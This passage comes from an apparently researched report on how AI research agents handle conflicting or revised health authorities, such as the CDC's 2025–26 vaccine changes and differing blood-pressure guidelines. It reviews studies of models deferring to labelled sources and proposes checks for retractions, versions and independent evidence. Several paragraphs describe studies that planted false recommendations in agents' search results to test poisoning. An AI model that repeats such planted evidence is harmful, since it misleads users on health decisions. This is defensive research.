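The AAP and other medical societies opposed the January schedule and published their own. The AAP still recommends routine influenza, rotavirus, hepatitis A and meningitis vaccines. It also sued with other medical groups, so it is a party to the dispute as well as a source on it. On 16 March a federal court in Massachusetts suspended the January schedule and restored the version from May 2025. It also suspended the appointments of 13 of Kennedy's committee members and the votes they had taken. According to CSPI, an American consumer group, the judge found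 that Kennedy had probably broken the law on how agencies make decisions. The ruling was about procedure, so an agent shouldn't cite it as a finding on which vaccines children need.

The government appealed in April. On 29 May Trump signed an order calling HHS's assessment a "guiding resource" for the federal government, and on 10 August he signed another. *The unharmonious 2026 child and adolescent immunization schedule* (2026), a Contemporary Pediatrics commentary critical of the administration, describes the August order as calling for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots once they are available in the country, and a separate visit for each childhood vaccine where feasible. The order's stated aim is "maximal parental choice". In Texas Public Radio's *Trump order scales back childhood vaccines, drawing pediatricians’ opposition* (2026), the AAP objects that the order lacks scientific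 support, makes vaccination harder for parents and leaves children exposed to preventable diseases.

The appeal was still pending on 6 October, when judges at a hearing questioned parts of the March order and one couldn't tell what authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. An American parent who asked for "the childhood schedule" that month could therefore have got any of three answers: the May 2025 schedule that the court had restored, the January 2026 schedule that the president backed, or the AAP's schedule, which some states had adopted in their own policies.

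On 23 September HHS rewrote another CDC page, the guidance for clinicians on COVID-19 vaccines. CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* describes comparing it word for word with the May 2025 version to find out what had changed. An agent reading only the live page couldn't make that comparison.

### How one chatbot handled the question

Little published evidence shows how chatbots have handled the CDC's reversal. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of public conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X, reproduces one related exchange. A user asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that some people blame for autism. Grok cited CDC data showing that they are usually mild, then added that "some studies" suggest it may be more toxic when combined with another form of mercury. The user later asked whether the CDC was reliable.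 Grok answered that the agency had a strong record but wasn't flawless, and mentioned its inconsistent messages during the pandemic.

The researchers chose this single conversation as an example, so it can't show how Grok usually answers, let alone how other chatbots do. But Grok's last answer judges the agency as a whole, which is of little use to someone deciding whether to believe a particular page. Readers can reasonably rely on the CDC's long record when judging pages its scientists wrote, but that record helps little with a page that changed without their knowledge.

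### Ranking, counting and taking the newest

The simplest way for developers to resolve such conflicts is to rank the authorities in advance and have the agent follow the highest. If the American guideline ranks above NICE, the agent will give a patient in England with a reading of 134/84 a diagnosis that their own doctor wouldn't make. On vaccines, almost anyone ranking American sources before 2025 would have put the CDC first, so the agent would have preferred the new autism page to the AAP's reply. The developer could demote the CDC only after noticing the change, and doing so would also demote the many CDC pages that hadn't changed.

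Taking the majority works better on autism, where the AAP and nearly every other medical body reject the CDC's new position. It works badly on blood pressure because the majority changes with the question. Two of the three guidelines don't call 134/84 hypertension, but two of the three recommend drugs for a high-risk patient who still has that reading after three months of lifestyle changes. Counting more bodies could reverse the majority for drugs. *Elevated blood pressure and hypertension* notes that the European Society of Cardiology recommends treatment below 140/90 for more patients than the European Society of Hypertension or Germany's national guideline does.

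The voting rule matters too. HHS also counted authorities in its assessment, but it treated a vaccine as "non-consensus" unless all the peer countries recommended it. A vaccine that 19 of 20 countries recommended would have failed that test but easily won a majority vote. A count can also mislead if several bodies have copied one of the others.

Choosing the newest document fails in both cases. Of the three blood pressure guidelines, NICE's was changed most recently, in February 2026. But NICE's *Update information* shows that this change added the healthy-living advice for people below the threshold for hypertension. The committee last reviewed the evidence on diagnosis in 2019, before either of the other guidelines came out. On autism, the newest CDC page was the misleading one. After March 2026, the newest CDC schedule was also the wrong choice for a user who wanted to know which one was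 in force, because the court had restored an older one.

If an institution had copied a curated corpus before November 2025, its copy would still have had the CDC's earlier statement on autism. The delay in updating would have protected users from the revised statement, but only by luck, since the same delay also leaves such a corpus with outdated guidelines.

### Following the user's country, or reporting the dispute

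An agent could instead follow the authority where the user lives. This is a sensible default for blood pressure, because it matches what the user's doctor will probably do and what the local health system offers. But the agent has to know where the user lives, and it may still find more than one answer. Both a national guideline and the European one apply to German patients. In the United States, the AAP and the CDC both advise parents, and the answer may also depend on the state.

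The official vaccine schedule matters even to someone who disagrees with it, because federal and state laws refer to CDC or ACIP recommendations when they set out which vaccines insurers must cover and who may give them. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) reported in March that major insurers had promised to cover the earlier schedule until the end of 2026. An agent should therefore be able to tell a parent separately what the government recommends, what the AAP recommends, and what insurance will pay for.

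The rule fails on the question of whether vaccines cause autism. An agent that followed the national authority would give an American parent and a British parent different answers. Countries can reasonably recommend different vaccines, but whether a vaccine causes autism doesn't depend on where the child lives.

The remaining option is to report the disagreement. For the patient with a reading of 134/84, a good answer would give the local recommendation first, then mention that other guidelines set different thresholds for high blood pressure and that the person's overall risk matters more than the label. For breast screening, it would do the same and include the likely benefits and harms. This takes more words, and some users only want to know what to do, but it is accurate and gives them something to discuss with a doctor.

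Reporting the autism dispute as one body's word against another's would mislead people, particularly because so many are unsure. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* describes polling in which 63% of American adults had heard the false claim that MMR vaccines are proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5% thought it was definitely true, but most answered only "probably true" or "probably false". An agent that told them "the CDC and pediatricians disagree" would be reporting a real disagreement but omitting the most important fact about it, that the studies overwhelmingly support one side.

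No single rule handles both disagreements and reversals, but an agent could do fairly well by first separating questions of fact from questions of what to recommend. For a recommendation, it can start with the user's own authority and report serious disagreement. For a fact, it should compare the studies behind each position and treat an official reversal without new evidence as a warning sign. Many questions contain both. A parent who asks whether a baby needs the rotavirus vaccine is asking how well it works, how dangerous the disease is where they live, and whether the benefit is worth another dose. Authorities with the same evidence can reasonably disagree only about the last of these.

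## How models respond to a source's authority

Source deference is a model's tendency to accept a claim because of who is said to have made it. An agent that compares the studies behind two positions has to judge them on their merits rather than by the prestige of their sources. An allowlist could increase source deference, because the prompt may state that every source is approved or the model may recognise a respected name in a web address. The model might then read a retracted paper or an outdated guideline less critically than the same text on an unknown site.

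No published study appears to have tested this with a real allowlist. Several 2026 studies come fairly close, and most are variations on one experiment.

### Changing only the label

Researchers ask a model a question and record its answer. They then repeat the question with a claim attached, changing only the source they name for the claim. If the model changes its answer more often with one named source than with another, the source's name is the likely cause of the difference.

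Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions with and without a note that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. With the note, seven of the models changed 45% to 88% of the answers they had gotten right without it. Google's Gemma 4, for example, changed its answer on 476 of 757 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 0.6%, so models don't inevitably defer this much.

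Gemma 4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time when a note in the prompt suggested it tentatively, 21% when the note asserted it confidently and 67% when the note cited an authoritative source. All the notes named the same wrong answer, so the model was responding to the claim of authority and not just to an extra sentence in the prompt.

### Deferring to sources and agreeing with users

AI developers already try to stop models from agreeing with whatever a user asserts, a fault called sycophancy. To test whether deference to sources is the same fault, Kumar and Chopra had either a verified source or a user who claimed to be an expert endorse the same wrong answer. The source's endorsement raised the share of wrong answers from xAI's Grok 4.20 by 79.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for the user's. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the source's endorsement raised it by 34.5 points, while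 the user's had no effect. One model, OLMo 2, responded about equally to both.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the user was only "pretty sure" while the source was "verified". Better evidence comes from the models' internal activity. In each model, the team identified one pattern that went with endorsement by a source and another that went with endorsement by a user, then removed them one at a time. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 77.5 points but slightly increased agreement with wrong users. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with users by 16.1 points and with sources by 9.4. The two patterns were also clearly separate in Qwen3.5 and partly separate in OLMo 3.1. The method gave no clear answer for OLMo 2 or Gemma 4.

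A model that resists pressure from its users may therefore still defer to a source on the allowlist, and a developer who tests only for sycophancy won't detect this.

### Rank and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested which kinds of source a model favours when two sources conflict. They gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings and organisations, and attributed each fact to a made-up source. Government ranked first overall, and eleven of the models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

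Repetition overturned this ranking. When a government agency gave one version and a single social media account gave the other twice, every model favoured the account. The repetition shifted the models' probabilities by an average of 30 points. Two different accounts with the same text had a similar effect (34 points), but naming both accounts above a single copy of the text had little effect (6 points). The models were apparently responding to how often the text appeared, not to how many sources supported it. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

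An allowlist keeps out most social media accounts, but an agent can still encounter the same evidence more than once. It may find the same paper on the publisher's site, PubMed Central and Europe PMC, or read two meta-analyses that both depend on one bad trial, as meta-analyses of ivermectin did.

Search agents may be less sensitive to plain repetition. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues planted false recommendations in the search results of agents built on 13 models. The agents endorsed them more often as the number of different sources rose, but repeating one source had no effect. The two studies differ in many ways, including their models and their use of invented facts, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. Both results suggest that several listed sites relying on the same mistaken study could mislead an agent, since it would treat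 them as different sources.

### Real names have little effect

Labels such as "government agency" are cruder than what an agent sees on the web. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models using the names of 132 real news sites of varying reliability. They asked each model for a number, told it that one of the sites had given a different figure, and recorded how much it changed its answer. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable of two sites only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity had a slightly larger effect than its reliability, but both effects were tiny. Newer and larger models did no better.

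These results are consistent with the large effect of the word "verified", because Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news sites with one another, and a model that believed all of them equally would also have scored at chance. Together, the two studies suggest that being told by the developer that its sources are verified may change a model's answers far more than the sites' names do. If so, a hard filter the model doesn't know about should encourage less deference than a prompt that describes the list as approved, but nobody has compared them.

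### When deferring is right

Deference is often the right response, because the point of giving a model sources is to correct what it gets wrong. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, a source is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the source is right is

(0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.83.

A model that always deferred to the source would be right in about five of every six disagreements. It would still lose marks on a test that counts only how often models accept false claims, while a model that ignored every source would get full marks.

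A fair test therefore has to measure both whether models reject false claims and whether they accept true ones. Kumar and Chopra report only the first as their main result, though they recommend measuring both. Schuster and colleagues can't measure either, because neither version of an invented fact is true. Ashkinaze and colleagues measure both, and the results were poor. The models moved towards the truth in 21.3% of trials. In 22.1% they started with a wrong answer and moved further from the truth, and in another 8.2% they abandoned a correct answer.

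Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give the clearest account of the trade-off. They asked five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt that contained the answer. After the model answered, the prompt reported that another assistant disagreed, sometimes described as a specialist in the subject. If a model's first answers are right with probability *a*, it changes right answers at rate *h* and wrong ones at rate *b*, then the change in accuracy is

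(1 − *a*) × *b* − *a* × *h*.

In one version of the test, GPT-4o-mini was right 91.8% of the time at first. After an expert disagreed, it corrected 70.0% of its mistakes but also abandoned 27.7% of its right answers. Its accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points (0.082 × 0.700 − 0.918 × 0.277 ≈ −0.197). It was about 2.5 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but it would have had to be more than 11 times as likely to keep its accuracy from falling.

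Expert disagreement lowered the accuracy of all five models in the main test, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. The "expert" always contradicted the model's first answer, so it was right only when the model had been wrong, which was about 8% of the time for GPT-4o-mini. Operators would soon remove a source that unreliable from their allowlists, so these losses are a poor guide to how much accuracy an agent with an allowlist would lose.

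The expert label itself did less harm than the disagreement. Compared with an anonymous assistant, the label lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5.2 points, made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 4, and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by 2.4 points. In the cleanest comparison, where both assistants gave the same two-sentence argument, the expert label made three models change their answers 4 to 6 points more often, and four newer models 2 points more often on average. Adding that the expert "may be wrong" reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of changed answers from 7.8% to 1.4%. A developer could easily add similar words to a prompt that describes approved sources, but doing so might also make the model reject good corrections.

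### Citations can also make models suspicious

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested models on 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Three small models answered the full set, and four others answered a sample of 15,000. Adding either kind of citation raised every model's overall error rate. When a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim, error rates rose by 3 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

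For some models, scepticism of the citations explains this better than the effect of authority, which is the paper's explanation. The three models whose errors rose most on true claims (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) made fewer errors on false claims when a fabricated citation was present. They seem to have become more sceptical of any claim with such a citation, true or false. They had some reason to be, since half of the citations came from a different field from the claim. Only the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini accepted more false claims, by up to about 5 points.

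The prestige of the cited journal made no consistent difference, so a fake citation to an obscure journal worked as well as one to a famous journal. The number of prompts makes the details look more certain than they are. A small model graded the answers, and the "real" citations for general knowledge came from unrelated papers.

### Respectable form, impossible numbers

A model can also defer to a source because it looks rigorous. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates. One source described a sound method but sometimes reported impossible statistics, such as a margin of error dozens of times too small for its 2,400 customers. When asked to review that claim alone, the models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, impossible statistics increased the source's influence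 about three-quarters as much as valid ones did.

Instructions to check the numbers reduced the influence of impossible statistics in several models, but usually reduced the influence of valid ones too. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, though the term seems to fit Claude Opus 4.5 less well. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the source and 1 means adopting its estimate, a general instruction to check the statistics lowered that model's reliance by 0.24 for impossible numbers and only 0.05 for valid ones. The two reductions were much closer for most of the other models. If the study had included only impossible statistics, the instruction would have appeared to work for all of them.

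### Telling a model that its sources are approved

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) come closest to testing an allowlist in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*. They gave fact-checking models 1,584 claims with evidence, labelled each source as high or low in reliability, and then swapped the labels without changing the text. Changing the labels from low to high made one small Qwen3 model about 6 points more confident and about 6 points less likely to ask for another search. Nearly every other comparison went in the same direction. So a label of approval probably makes a model somewhat less inclined to check further.

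Swapping the labels also changed 4% to 23% of the confident verdicts from Qwen3 models and up to half of those from an older fact-checking model. Most of these changes were to or from "not enough information", which is a defensible verdict when a source is labeled unreliable. But some verdicts switched between "supported" and "refuted", although the evidence was the same. The models were small, and they only indicated whether to search again, without running the search. The study also compared high labels with low ones, whereas an allowlist gives every source the same approval.

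It may matter where the approval appears. A developer would normally put it in the system message, which holds an agent's standing instructions. Kumar and Chopra tried moving their endorsement of a wrong answer there, or into a retrieved document:

| Model | Wrong answers, separate note | Wrong answers, system message | Wrong answers, retrieved document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 84.9% | 26.8% | 41.0% |
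| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.4% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 89.1% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 82.7% | 42.9% | 64.0% |

The endorsement worked less well in both places, so the headline figures probably overstate the risk for an agent, though the remaining rates are still high. Those rates also come from tests of a note that vouched for one particular answer, which is a stronger cue than a general statement that a site is approved. But a prompt that also tells the model to trust its documents over its own memory can increase deference, as it did in Ahmed and colleagues' test of outdated documents.

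Real agents can also look for more evidence. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) found that two models recommended fake brands less often when they could keep searching than when they had to answer from a fixed set of pages. With further searching, they weren't reliably better at explaining what was wrong with the evidence, and their answers were less useful in some respects. An allowlist might remove part of the benefit of searching by limiting where the agent can look.

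Studies of working agents have not established whether agents read a source less critically when told it is trusted. *Attacks by Content* (2025) reported no known research on how agents weigh evidence about a claim together with evidence about its source. Einarsson and colleagues put a list of trusted sites in a live system's prompt, but they measured which sites it cited, not how critically it read them. To test this directly, researchers could plant mistakes in some of a set of pages, then give an agent the same set with and without a statement that its institution had approved the pages. They would count the mistakes the agent repeated, the correct information it rejected and the extra searches it ran. Any hospital could run this test with its own list before putting an agent into use.

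## Checking the document as well as the site

Once a source has passed the allowlist, an agent can check the document itself, mostly with free public databases. The table lists eight checks in the order an agent could run them.

| Check | Input | Where to look | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the document | The page's address and text | The DOI or PubMed number, compared with the title and authors in Crossref | A confirmed identifier, or none | Guidelines and web pages with no identifier |
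| 2. Look up its status | The identifier | Crossref with Retraction Watch data, and PubMed | Retraction, expression of concern, correction, or no notice found | Bad papers that no journal has acted on |
| 3. Establish peer review | The identifier | Crossref's record type, PubMed's publication type, the journal's site | Reviewed, unreviewed or unclear | Careless reviewing |
| 4. Find the latest version | The identifier, or the title and issuing body | The preprint server, the issuing body's site, guideline registries | Current, superseded or unclear | Outdated advice that the body hasn't replaced |
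| 5. Identify who could write the passage | The address and the passage's place on the page | The site's rules, the page's layout, the account name | Staff, an outside contributor or anyone | Hijacked subdomains |
| 6. Trace the main evidence | The studies the document relies on | Checks 1 to 4, repeated for each study | Intact, weakened or gone | Flawed studies still in good standing |
| 7. Look for independent support | Other documents that make the same claim | Their studies, authors and data | The number of separate bodies of evidence | Errors that separate teams share |
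| 8. Answer, qualify or decline | The results so far | A rule set in advance | What the user sees | Anything the other checks missed |

If any of these checks produces no result, for example because a database is down, the agent should record it as "unknown", not as a pass or a fail. No published study appears to have tested the whole sequence, though there is useful evidence on several steps.

### Finding the right record

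Most journal articles and preprints have a DOI, which the agent can take from the page and look up. This check can go badly wrong, as *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to nothing and that AI had invented them. The corrected version, from November, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

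The first version classed 939 citations as phantoms, many of them because software that extracted references from PDFs had added stray text to the end of valid DOIs. When İlter looked them up properly, at least 652 led to the cited work, and İlter traced none to a fabricated reference. So a failed lookup is poor evidence that a document doesn't exist.

Two of the 13 fabricated references used a real paper's identifier but altered its title and invented or added authors, so looking up the identifier would succeed. An agent should check that the identifier works and that the title and authors match the paper it leads to.

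Many guidelines and health agency pages have no DOI. For these, the agent has only a title, an issuing body and perhaps a date, and the retraction databases are no help.

### Looking up retractions

Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch Database in September 2023 and made it public. Retraction Watch updates the database every working day, according to Crossref's documentation (*Retraction Watch*). An agent can download the whole file or look up one paper at a time.

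An agent checking for a retraction has to read the right field. A retraction notice often has its own DOI, and so its own record. Crossref explains that the "updated-by" field in the paper's record shows whether and when the journal retracted it. The "update-to" field is in the notice's record and points back to the paper. An agent that looked for "update-to" in the paper's record would find nothing, and could conclude that the paper had not been retracted.

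Databases also make the opposite mistake of listing retraction notices as retracted papers. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* examined 201 items by hand from a combined list of supposed retractions and found that 59 were notices.

The kind of notice matters as well. Crossref's file distinguishes retractions, corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements. OpenAlex, a free index of research, reduced these to a single yes-or-no field. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2024), in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*, found that it was marking papers as retracted if they had any notice. One of these was the widely cited 2020 paper that introduced a PCR test for the new coronavirus, which its journal had corrected but never retracted. In March 2024, OpenAlex fixed about 2,300 wrongly marked records, roughly one in 20 of the 47,720 retractions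 it had listed that month.

No database lists every retraction. Sebo and Sebo (2025), in *Assessing database accuracy for article retractions*, searched three databases for retractions in 20 medical journals and found 35. Retraction Watch listed 32 and PubMed listed 25. Seven of the ten that PubMed missed were by one author in one journal, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. In a far larger comparison, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, found that PubMed flagged 88.8% of the retracted papers that had both a PubMed number and a Retraction Watch entry.

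Retraction Watch had the best coverage in Sebo and Sebo's study but also the most mistakes in its records. It had at least one wrong detail for 16 of the 35 papers, most often the year of publication, the article type or an author's name. An agent should therefore match papers by DOI rather than by author and year where it can.

Broader comparisons also find a lot of disagreement. *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Salami, McCumber and Schneider, 2024) compared four databases and found discrepancies for more than one in five of the 49,924 items that at least one of them listed as retracted. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* extended the comparison to 11 databases and again found low agreement.

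There is good reason to query at least two sources for retractions. In *Retracted articles* (2026), a post on the support forum of the reference manager Zotero, a user described a paper that its publisher had marked as retracted in Crossref on 1 December 2025. Zotero still wasn't flagging it about four months later. The user suspected that Zotero checked only Retraction Watch's entries, not those from publishers.

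Coverage of older retractions can be very good. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of papers retracted at least two years earlier, and OpenAlex flagged 392 of the 397 sampled papers it held. The same study checked retracted papers in a collection used to train language models, and for 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A model trained on that text alone could not have learned about most of these retractions, so the agent needs to look up retractions even if the model seems well informed.

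If a lookup finds nothing, the agent should report "no notice found", which is a weaker claim than "sound". MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that Ivan Oransky of Retraction Watch is careful not to call the organization's database comprehensive, because making it accurate requires manual work.

### Peer review, versions and authorship

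Crossref's record type separates preprints from journal articles, but journals also publish editorials and letters that may not be peer reviewed. PubMed's publication types label many of these. Neither database shows how careful the reviewers were. MIT Technology Review reports that Oransky and others want models to have access to reviewers' reports and to critiques on PubPeer, a site where researchers discuss published papers. An agent could then see what the reviewers objected to.

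The latest version of a preprint is usually easy to find. arXiv lists every version on a paper's main page, but old versions stay available at their own addresses. An agent that opened the first version of İlter's paper could report a fabrication rate more than 100 times the corrected one.

Guidelines are harder to check because they have no equivalent of Crossref. The Guidelines International Network keeps a library of guidelines from many countries, but no registry covers them all, and the US government's National Guideline Clearinghouse closed in 2018. An agent will often have to search the issuing body's site for a newer edition. When a body rewrites a page at the same address, as the CDC did with its page on autism, the agent also needs an older copy to notice the change.

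An agent has to look below the level of the domain to establish who could have written a passage. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for social media, as part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. The tool looks up links to X by account, so a warning about one account doesn't apply to the BBC's account. 72 people surveyed at a fact-checking conference rated their satisfaction with it at 3.56 out of 5 on average, which doesn't show how often its warnings were right. Region masking could do something similar for comments and reviews on other sites.

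### Tracing the main evidence

The VITALITY study showed why an agent should also run the earlier checks on the main studies behind a review or guideline.

Distrusting any paper that cites retracted work would be much quicker. Mohasel Arjomandi tested how well such citations predict retraction, using 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023. The study recorded which papers cited work that had been retracted by January 2024, then counted how many were themselves retracted by the end of October 2026.

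Of papers with one retracted reference, 0.27% were later retracted, compared with 0.035% of papers with none. Part of the gap arose because retractions cluster in certain journals, but among papers from the same journal and year, the odds were still about three times as high. A retracted reference is therefore a real warning sign, but it produces many false alarms. Of the 218,561 papers that cited retracted work, only 683, or about one in 320, were later retracted. Most retracted papers also lacked this sign, since 84% of them had cited no retracted work.

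These figures may slightly understate how well the shortcut works, because a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Reviews made up 70% of the papers with five or more retracted references, and journals almost never retract reviews. Some of those reviews may have pooled bad data, while others may have cited the retracted papers only to explain why they excluded them. A retracted reference is therefore a good reason to check how the review used it, but not to reject the review.

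### Why five sources can count as one and a half

Agents often treat agreement between several reputable sites as confirmation. That agreement is weaker evidence when the sites could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose that *n* sources each estimate the same quantity, such as how much a drug reduces deaths. Their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average estimate is then

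(σ² ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If *m* sources had unrelated errors, their average would have a variance of σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With five sources and a correlation of 0.6, this is

5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 1.5.

Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.6 the effective number of independent sources can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

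The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, and the true value would be hard to measure. Researchers would need many questions with known answers on which the sources had made mistakes. The correlation would also vary by subject. It could be close to 1 for five health sites that all summarise one trial, and much lower for five trials in different countries.

Thelwall's test of three models on retracted papers allows a rough calculation for models instead of websites. All 161 papers had been retracted, so every "not retracted" answer was a mistake, and all three models made that mistake on 125 of them. The correlations between pairs of models range from 0.58 to 0.78 and average about 0.65, so the three models count as about 1.3 independent models. The formula strictly applies to averages, not yes-or-no answers, but the result suggests that asking several models to check one another from memory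 would add little.

The fabricated apixaban trial mentioned earlier is an extreme example. Bakker and colleagues report that when researchers removed it from the 22 meta-analyses, 87% of the affected estimates no longer favoured the drug and another 5% favoured the comparison treatment. A reader who found most of those meta-analyses in agreement would have had far less confirmation than it seemed, because they all included the same fabricated trial.

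*Dead Science Walking* warns that AI could make this worse. Several AI systems may draw the same false conclusion from the same incomplete literature, and later systems may then cite their reports as independent findings. The paper describes this as the hardest to audit of its four failure modes, because each report can look reasonable on its own.

For a medical question, an agent could avoid guessing *r* by counting the underlying trials instead of the pages. Two reviews that pool the same eight trials interpret the same evidence. Counting trials would catch the most obvious kind of shared error, but not every kind, since separate trials can have the same design flaw.

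### A score for using retracted work

*Dead Science Walking* also proposes a score for how well an AI system avoids relying on retracted papers:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) ÷ max(1, all citations that support a claim).

The "max" prevents division by zero when an answer has no citations. An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper with no warning, scores 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. Mentioning a retracted paper to explain its retraction does not lower the score.

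The paper estimates that a system citing broadly from PubMed may often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare. That agrees with the retraction rate given earlier for clinical and life sciences, 14.65 per 10,000, which would produce an average of about 0.9985. A system could therefore get an almost perfect score without checking for retractions.

The average can also hide complete failure on the questions that matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that a benchmark has 1,000 questions and every answer has ten supporting citations. On 980 ordinary questions the system cites no retracted papers and scores 1. On 20 questions about contested treatments it cites one retracted paper every time and scores 0.9. The average is

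(980 × 1 + 20 × 0.9) ÷ 1,000 = 0.998,

although the system failed on every contested question. *Dead Science Walking* recognises the problem and notes that the score becomes informative on contested or fraud-prone subjects. A benchmark should therefore report those questions separately, along with the share of answers that contain any unflagged retracted paper. In this example that share would be 2% overall and 100% for the contested questions.

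The score has other weaknesses. Adding sound but unimportant citations raises it, so one retracted paper lowers the score by 0.2 in an answer with five citations but by only 0.02 in an answer with 50, even if the conclusion depends on it equally in both. An answer scores a perfect 1 if it has no citations, or if it relies entirely on a review full of retracted trials, as long as the review itself hasn't been retracted. The score is still worth having because it is easy to compute from Crossref's data, but the paper proposes it without testing it on any system.

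### One question through all eight checks

A reasonable rule for an agent's last check before it starts would be to discard any document that a journal has retracted or a newer edition has replaced, unless the question is about the past. The agent would qualify its answer if the best remaining source is unreviewed, has an expression of concern or has an unknown status. It would decline to answer only if no usable source is left. For a question about a dose, where a mistake can injure someone, the agent could also decline if the source's status is unknown.

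Suppose a user asks whether ivermectin lowers the risk of dying from COVID-19. The agent has a strict medical allowlist, and its search returns the meta-analysis by Bryant and colleagues, which reported 62% fewer deaths.

1. **Identity.** The agent looks up the DOI in Crossref and finds the same title and authors.
2. **Status.** It finds no retraction, but it does find an expression of concern. Bakker and colleagues report that the journal published this because of flaws in two of the studies the review included. The agent should check PubMed as well as Crossref here, since Crossref warns that its coverage of such notices is less complete than its coverage of retractions.
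3. **Peer review.** The review appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, so it passes.
4. **Version.** Assume that the agent finds no later edition.
5. **Authorship.** The review's authors wrote the passage, and readers can't edit it.
6. **Evidence.** The agent gets the list of 15 trials behind the figure for deaths and looks up each one. Elgazzar's preprint has been withdrawn. Without it the review still shows 49% fewer deaths, but without both of the flawed studies the finding no longer holds.
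7. **Support.** Suppose four other listed pages repeat the 62%. With an illustrative correlation of 0.9, because they all rely on this review, the five pages count as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 sources. Against them are the later large trials, which recruited their own patients and found no useful effect.
8. **Decision.** The agent has good evidence from elsewhere, so it doesn't need to decline. It answers that large trials found no useful effect, and adds that an early review suggesting otherwise depended on flawed studies.

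An agent that stopped after the list match, or checked only whether the review had been retracted, would have reported 62% fewer deaths. If the flawed studies had still been in good standing and the journal hadn't yet published its expression of concern, the sixth check would have found nothing wrong. The agent would then have depended on the large trials to correct the answer.

The lookups are easy for software, since querying two databases about the review and its 15 trials takes only 32 requests. Getting an accurate list of the trials is probably harder, because many reviews give it only in a figure or a supplementary file. If two authorities still disagree after these checks, the agent needs the conflict rules from the section on disagreeing authorities.

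### Systems that already run some of the checks

Consensus, a search tool for researchers, cited fewer retracted papers after it added retraction data. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. In an August test, it cited five of the same papers.

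That is a large improvement for what seems a fairly simple change, but the test covered only 21 papers on one subject, and the company may have changed other things over the summer. The report doesn't give the cost or show whether Consensus also began to leave out sound papers. Elicit told the magazine that it removes papers flagged by OpenAlex, so it would also remove any that OpenAlex flags by mistake.

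In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tried several tools on individual retracted papers. He reports that the research tool Undermind caught a retraction when the title in its data included the word "RETRACTED". Undermind had missed one in an earlier test, and Tay attributes the difference to the data it had. But a researcher interviewed in Retraction Watch's *‘A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing’* (2024) says that even within one database, the mark may be in the title, the abstract or another field.

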